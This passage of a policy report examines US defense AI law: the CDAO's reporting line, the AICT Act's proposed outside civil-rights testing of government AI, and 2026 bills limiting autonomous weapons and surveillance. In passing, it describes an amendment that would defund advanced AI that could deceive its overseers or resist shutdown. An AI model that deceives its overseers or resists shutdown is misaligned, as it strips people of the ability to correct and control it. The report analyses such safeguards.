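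The Congressional Research Service calls the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the JAIC's first director, said the force would take it to mean that AI "isn't a priority", whatever the intent. In his memo, Feinberg presented the move as a way to connect AI research more closely with engineering and use in the field, and to settle who would look after the department's main AI platforms long term. Six days later, the CDAO (2025) also argued that it would speed up the department's use of AI.

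In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered a change in the government's terminology. Existing programs continue under the new name. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts have urged the office to publish more about its work, as the CDAO used to do.

### Whether the reporting line made a difference

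The best evidence that the law mattered is that Hicks cited it when setting up the CDAO, and that the office stayed at that level for more than two and a half years after the original requirement expired. But Hicks also wanted an "empowered" CDAO and might have chosen the same arrangement without section 232. The law also did not prevent Feinberg from changing that arrangement with a memo.

Feinberg's memo would be harder to reconcile with the law if Hicks had formally continued the requirement, because in that case the statute says the director "shall continue to report" to the Deputy Secretary and gives no end date. The Congressional Research Service doesn't raise this legal objection. It suggests that Congress could order a particular reporting line for the CDAO, which fits the view that the old requirement had lapsed.

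Section 101 of the Armed Forces Act had no expiry date and would have barred the Secretary from giving an under secretary authority over the JAIC. It might not have prevented the move, however, because it named only the JAIC, which no longer existed by 2025. Section 232 covers "any successor" to the center. A rule that had no expiry date and also covered successors would have protected the CDAO better than either section did.

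The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, also once reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, an arrangement that senior defense officials reportedly said had "impeded its influence". In the FY24 NDAA, Congress required its director to report directly to the Secretary. That reporting line was still in place in October 2026, according to a source cited in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'* (Vincent, 2026), who said the unit's new head would report to Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth may simply prefer it that way, but he would have to get around a statute to move the unit down again.

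There is a reasonable case against fixing such reporting lines in law. A Deputy Secretary has many direct reports and limited time, and an under secretary who cares about AI may help the office more than a deputy who doesn't. Access to senior leaders also can't replace staff. By February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The DIU's experience suggests that a lasting legal requirement can protect an office's position, but it doesn't show that the office will field more AI as a result.

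Congress has since tried to get senior leaders' attention through a committee. The NSCAI recommended a steering committee on emerging technology in 2020, and section 236 of the FY21 act allowed the Secretary to create one, but the provision expired in October 2024. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 required a similar body, the AI Futures Steering Committee. It was due by April 1, 2026, with the Deputy Secretary as a co-chair, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Its members include the CDAO and the under secretary who took over the CDAO's office in 2025, and it must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to LawAI.

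Current proposals to rewrite section 238 are mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human experts across many fields. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) lists a proposal to make the CDAO responsible for addressing threats from AGI. In June 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina offered a much longer amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would make the CDAO the leader of the Pentagon's AI activities and add work on AGI, including war games and plans for a crisis.

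Harrigan's text would leave the reporting provisions of section 238 unchanged, so it would not undo Feinberg's move. But it would give the Pentagon 180 days to assess how well the CDAO has performed its legal duties and to identify any deficiencies in its "organizational structure".

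## Testing government AI for its effects on people's rights

The AICT Act also addressed the harm that AI might do to Americans when soldiers, spies or federal agents use it. Outside organizations would have assessed some of the government's AI systems, and officials would have reported the results to Congress every year. Despite the word "transparency" in its title, the act would not have required anyone to publish anything.

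Section 7 of the U.S. Senate text sets out the whole procedure, which would have applied to the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI).

### How the tests would have worked

Suppose the FBI wants to buy a face-matching tool, which compares a photograph of an unknown suspect with millions of stored photographs and returns the closest matches.

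Before anyone could test the tool, NIST would have had to set up a program within 540 days to accredit testing organizations (certify that they are competent). To qualify, an organization would have had to be able to evaluate the "potential, direct privacy, civil rights, and civil liberties effects" of AI systems. NIST would have kept a list of the accredited organizations but would not have tested any systems itself.

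The agencies' privacy and civil liberties officers would then have written the criteria for deciding which systems needed a test. The FBI's officer, for example, might have included every tool that identifies people by their faces. The head of the FBI would have had to adopt the criteria and send any such tool to a laboratory on NIST's list.

The laboratory could then have measured how often the tool picks out an innocent person, and whether it does so more often for some ethnic groups than for others. It could also have looked at what happens to the photographs of people whom nobody suspects. To keep its accreditation, the laboratory would have had to:

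- use measures that suited the FBI's mission and legal powers
- develop ways to test both installed software and cloud services
- sign binding agreements under which the FBI and others could share confidential data with it
- agree with the FBI on how to handle the data and the results.

If the tool passed, the FBI would have submitted it for a second assessment, of its performance. A tester might have checked whether it still worked on blurred images from security cameras. The standard would have been NIST's risk management framework, which Congress had ordered in the FY21 NDAA as a guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. The tool would have needed both assessments before the FBI could buy, field or use it.

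Finally, the FBI's privacy and civil liberties officer would have included the results in a yearly report to Congress.

NIST published the framework in January 2023. If Congress had included section 7 in the FY22 NDAA, the accreditation program would have been due on June 20, 2023, so the timetable was tight but workable.

### Hard points in the text

The bill did not define a passing result. If the face-matching tool made twice as many false matches for one group as for another, the laboratory would have had to decide whether that was acceptable, unless NIST had set a standard through the accreditation program. A tool that failed could not have moved on to the performance assessment, but the bill only implied that the FBI could not buy it. It set no penalty for an agency that bought a failed tool anyway.

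The definition of "United States person" is odd because it lists only who is excluded, namely members of the armed forces and employees of the Department of Defense. An AI system that scored the Pentagon's own staff as security risks might therefore have escaped a test of its effects on them. The exclusion does not cover the FBI's staff. Section 7 also uses the phrase "individuals in the United States" for the people the officers had to consider when writing their criteria. That phrase covers both a soldier at a base in Texas and a foreign tourist. An agency might thus have had to send a system for testing because of its effects on soldiers, even though the expertise required of accredited testers concerned other people.

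The word "direct" could also have narrowed the tests. If the FBI gave a false match to a local police force and the police arrested the wrong person, a laboratory might have considered the arrest an indirect effect of the tool.

It is unclear whether the Department of Energy was covered. The 2021 announcement from the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich lists it among the agencies whose AI the accredited organizations would review, but section 7 does not name it. Section 7 of the U.S. Senate draft on Heinrich's website is the same as in S. 1705 apart from a missing bracket, so the department was not removed between the draft and the introduced bill. The announcement was probably a mistake, perhaps because the bill's section on recruiting names the department. However, the legal definition of the intelligence community includes the department's intelligence office, so section 7 would have covered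 that office but not the rest of the department.

### The case for outside testers, and the objections

An agency that wants a new tool and the company selling it are both poor judges of it. An accredited laboratory would have less reason to overlook a problem, and it could apply what it learned at one agency to the next. Outside testing is especially useful for secret systems, because researchers and journalists can't examine a classified surveillance program the way they can a commercial chatbot. A laboratory with security clearances might be the only outsider that ever examines one. The binding agreements in section 7 would have helped get companies to hand over confidential data.

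The laboratories might not have been very independent, though. They would have had to agree with the agency on how to handle results, and the bill did not prevent an agency from choosing the most lenient laboratory on the list. It also did not specify who would pay for the tests, and section 7 authorized no money.

Delay is a more serious objection for a military that wants to adopt AI quickly. Section 7 set no time limit for either assessment and made no exception for emergencies. It also conflicted with section 6 of the same bill, which called for "continuous update" of military AI. Section 7 did not specify whether a new version of a program needed a new test. If it did, laboratory testing would hold up software that changes every week most of the time, and if it didn't, the test results would soon apply only to a version no longer in use.

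The agencies could have avoided much of this delay by writing narrow criteria. That flexibility made section 7 practical but also easy to evade. The bill set no deadline for the criteria and named no type of system that always needed a test. Its definition of AI was very broad, so which systems were tested would have depended almost entirely on the criteria. It is also unclear whether the officers had to agree on one set of criteria or could each write their own. If they could write their own, the FBI might have tested a face-matching tool that the Army used without a test.

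The officers had some formal power, since the head of an agency had to adopt their criteria. But they would still have been limiting their own employer's plans. A short list of systems that always required testing, with face matching on it, would have put less pressure on them.

Secrecy would have remained a problem even if the tests were good. Congress could have used the reports to ask questions or cut funding, but the bill did not require a public version of them. Someone the FBI wrongly identified might never have learned that the tool it used had done badly in testing.

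### Research on safety and ethics

The AICT Act also defined AI safety as a field of research that includes technical work to reduce the "adverse and unintentional effects" of AI systems. It defined AI ethics as a field that includes "quantitative analysis" of the systems' effects on individuals and society, such as unfairness or discrimination.

Both definitions are narrower than the everyday meanings of the words. Deliberate misuse, such as a government using a reliable system to follow its critics, is not an unintentional effect. Quantitative analysis can show that a tool makes more mistakes with one group than with another, but it can't settle whether the police should have the tool. However, the word "includes" allows other work too.

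These definitions had little practical effect because the bill used the two terms only in a sense of Congress, a nonbinding statement of opinion. It said that the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, should add safety and ethics as themes for the agency's National AI Research Institutes "as soon as practicable". The NSF had begun that program in 2020 to support long-term research.

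The NSF later funded work on both ethics and safety. In May 2023 it announced an institute for trustworthy AI in law and society, led by the University of Maryland, which covers much of what the bill called ethics. The same year it opened a grant program for safety research, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Neither is good evidence that the bill had any influence, since Congress never adopted the statement and many researchers were asking for such funding by then.

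### What Congress passed instead

Congress did not enact accredited testing. The list of FY22 provisions from the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich describes the "modified version" of the AICT Act as two items, the digital infrastructure plan and the chief digital recruiting officer. Congress therefore kept some of the parts that would help the Pentagon adopt AI, but not the part that would have checked AI's effects on the public.

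An earlier law, section 235 of the FY21 NDAA, gave the Pentagon 180 days to assess whether it had the ability, resources and expertise to ensure that the AI it acquired was ethically and responsibly developed. The Pentagon then had to brief Congress. This self-assessment covered the department's capacity to judge AI, whereas section 7 would have covered individual systems.

The Advancing American AI Act, which Portman sponsored in 2021 with Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, requires federal agencies to keep inventories of their uses of AI and, as far as the law allows, to make them public. The advocacy group EPIC predicted only incremental gains in transparency and accountability in *Schumer Bill Would Dramatically Increase AI Funding* (2021). The standalone bill died on the Senate calendar in December 2022, according to LegiScan's *Advancing American AI Act* (2021), but Congress included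 its contents in the defense act for fiscal year 2023, which became law that month.

A public inventory goes further than section 7 in that citizens can read it. But they mainly learn from it that an agency uses, for example, a face-matching tool, and not how often the tool is wrong, which an independent test could measure. The inventories also largely omit the agencies that section 7 was meant to cover. The White House budget office's 2024 guidance excused the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from listing their uses of AI one by one.

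Portman retired from the Senate in January 2023. That year Heinrich worked with Senators Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds and Todd Young on AI provisions for the next defense act. The final act for fiscal year 2024 ordered a "bug bounty" program, which pays outsiders who find flaws in the AI models that the Pentagon uses. This program also brings in outside testers, but they look for weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, and a surveillance tool with no such weaknesses could still violate people's rights.

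### The bills of 2026

None of Heinrich and Portman's three bills set limits on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Section 7 might have covered such a weapon if it affected the rights of Americans, but the bill would not have banned it or required a person to approve its attacks. In 2026, several members of Congress proposed such limits.

They were reacting to changes in the Pentagon's policy. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that would make companies accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon took coercive measures against the company in February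 and March.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on March 17 (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use*, 2026). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on June 2. On June 4, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill on human responsibility for the use of force. In the House, Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina offered an amendment to the fiscal year 2027 defense bill.

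| Proposal | Use of AI on people in the United States | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| AICT Act, section 7 (2021) | Outside tests of selected systems | No limits |
| Slotkin | Ban on mass surveillance by the Pentagon | Ban on AI launching nuclear weapons and on autonomous killing without human authorization |
| Gillibrand | Ban on tracking, profiling or scoring US persons, with exceptions | Ban on most autonomous weapons unless Congress approves them; ban on AI choosing nuclear targets |
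| Kelly | Guidelines on unlawful uses of AI | People must be able to supervise and stop the use of force |
| Foushee | No money for surveillance that would require a warrant | No money for AI that enables the autonomous use of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons |

Gillibrand's bill offers the clearest comparison with section 7. It uses the definition of "United States person" from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers citizens and permanent residents, including soldiers. It also names the categories of AI that always need special approval, including support for lethal targeting and analysis of people in the United States. An official at least as senior as an under secretary would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had tested the system, reviewed its legality and arranged to monitor it. The Pentagon would notify the Armed Services Committees 15 days before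 first use, or within 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances. The named categories and the 48-hour exception address two weaknesses in section 7, its open-ended criteria and its lack of an emergency procedure. But the bill does not provide for accredited outside testers, so the Pentagon could do all the testing itself.

Kelly's bill would add a database of failures and near misses modeled on aviation safety, according to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*. Such a database can reveal problems that appear only after a system is in use, which section 7's tests would have missed.

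The U.S. House of Representatives' text of Foushee's amendment includes a publication requirement, which the AICT Act lacked. The Pentagon would have 180 days to report on the risks of its advanced AI, including domestic surveillance and loss of human control, and another 30 days to release an unclassified summary. The amendment would also cut off funding for any advanced system that could foreseeably deceive the people in charge of it or resist shutdown without human authorization. This wording is so broad that it might rule out many leading AI models, since it is hard to prove that a model could never deceive people or resist shutdown.

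### The defense bill for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the defense bill on June 10, 2026. Its AI provisions mostly follow a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and include substantial parts of Kelly's, according to Liang. They would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee did not adopt Gillibrand's ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

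The committee's text would also bar the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Liang finds the text's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. The provision closest to section 7 requires privacy impact assessments. Rocco describes this requirement, along with Pentagon reviews of AI models, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*.

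Testing also takes staff and money. The committee assigned the Pentagon's operational test office to check that autonomous systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. Accredited laboratories could have done some of the work, but they would also have needed funding.

Slotkin and Kelly both voted against the committee's bill, although it included AI limits they had sought. Slotkin objected to its $1.15 trillion for the Pentagon and its failure to address the war in Iran, according to her office's *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026). The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9, Small Wars Journal reported.

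Liang does not name Heinrich among the sponsors of the 2026 bills. That doesn't show whether he supports them, particularly since he no longer sits on the committee that wrote the Senate text. In May 2024 he, Schumer, Rounds and Young published a roadmap for AI policy that encouraged Senate committees to consider writing parts of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons into law. The committee's 2026 text would do this, which is at least consistent with what he supported in 2024.

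The House committee's weaker version would require the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons but leave more of the details to the department. President Trump had already ordered an update in a June 5 memorandum, which also called for removing "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid deployment of AI.

On July 14 the Senate voted 50 to 46 to end debate on taking up its defense authorization bill, short of the 60 votes required (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate still had only its committee's text (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On November 12 Democrats were still trying to remove an unrelated measure on cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense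 bill*, 2026).
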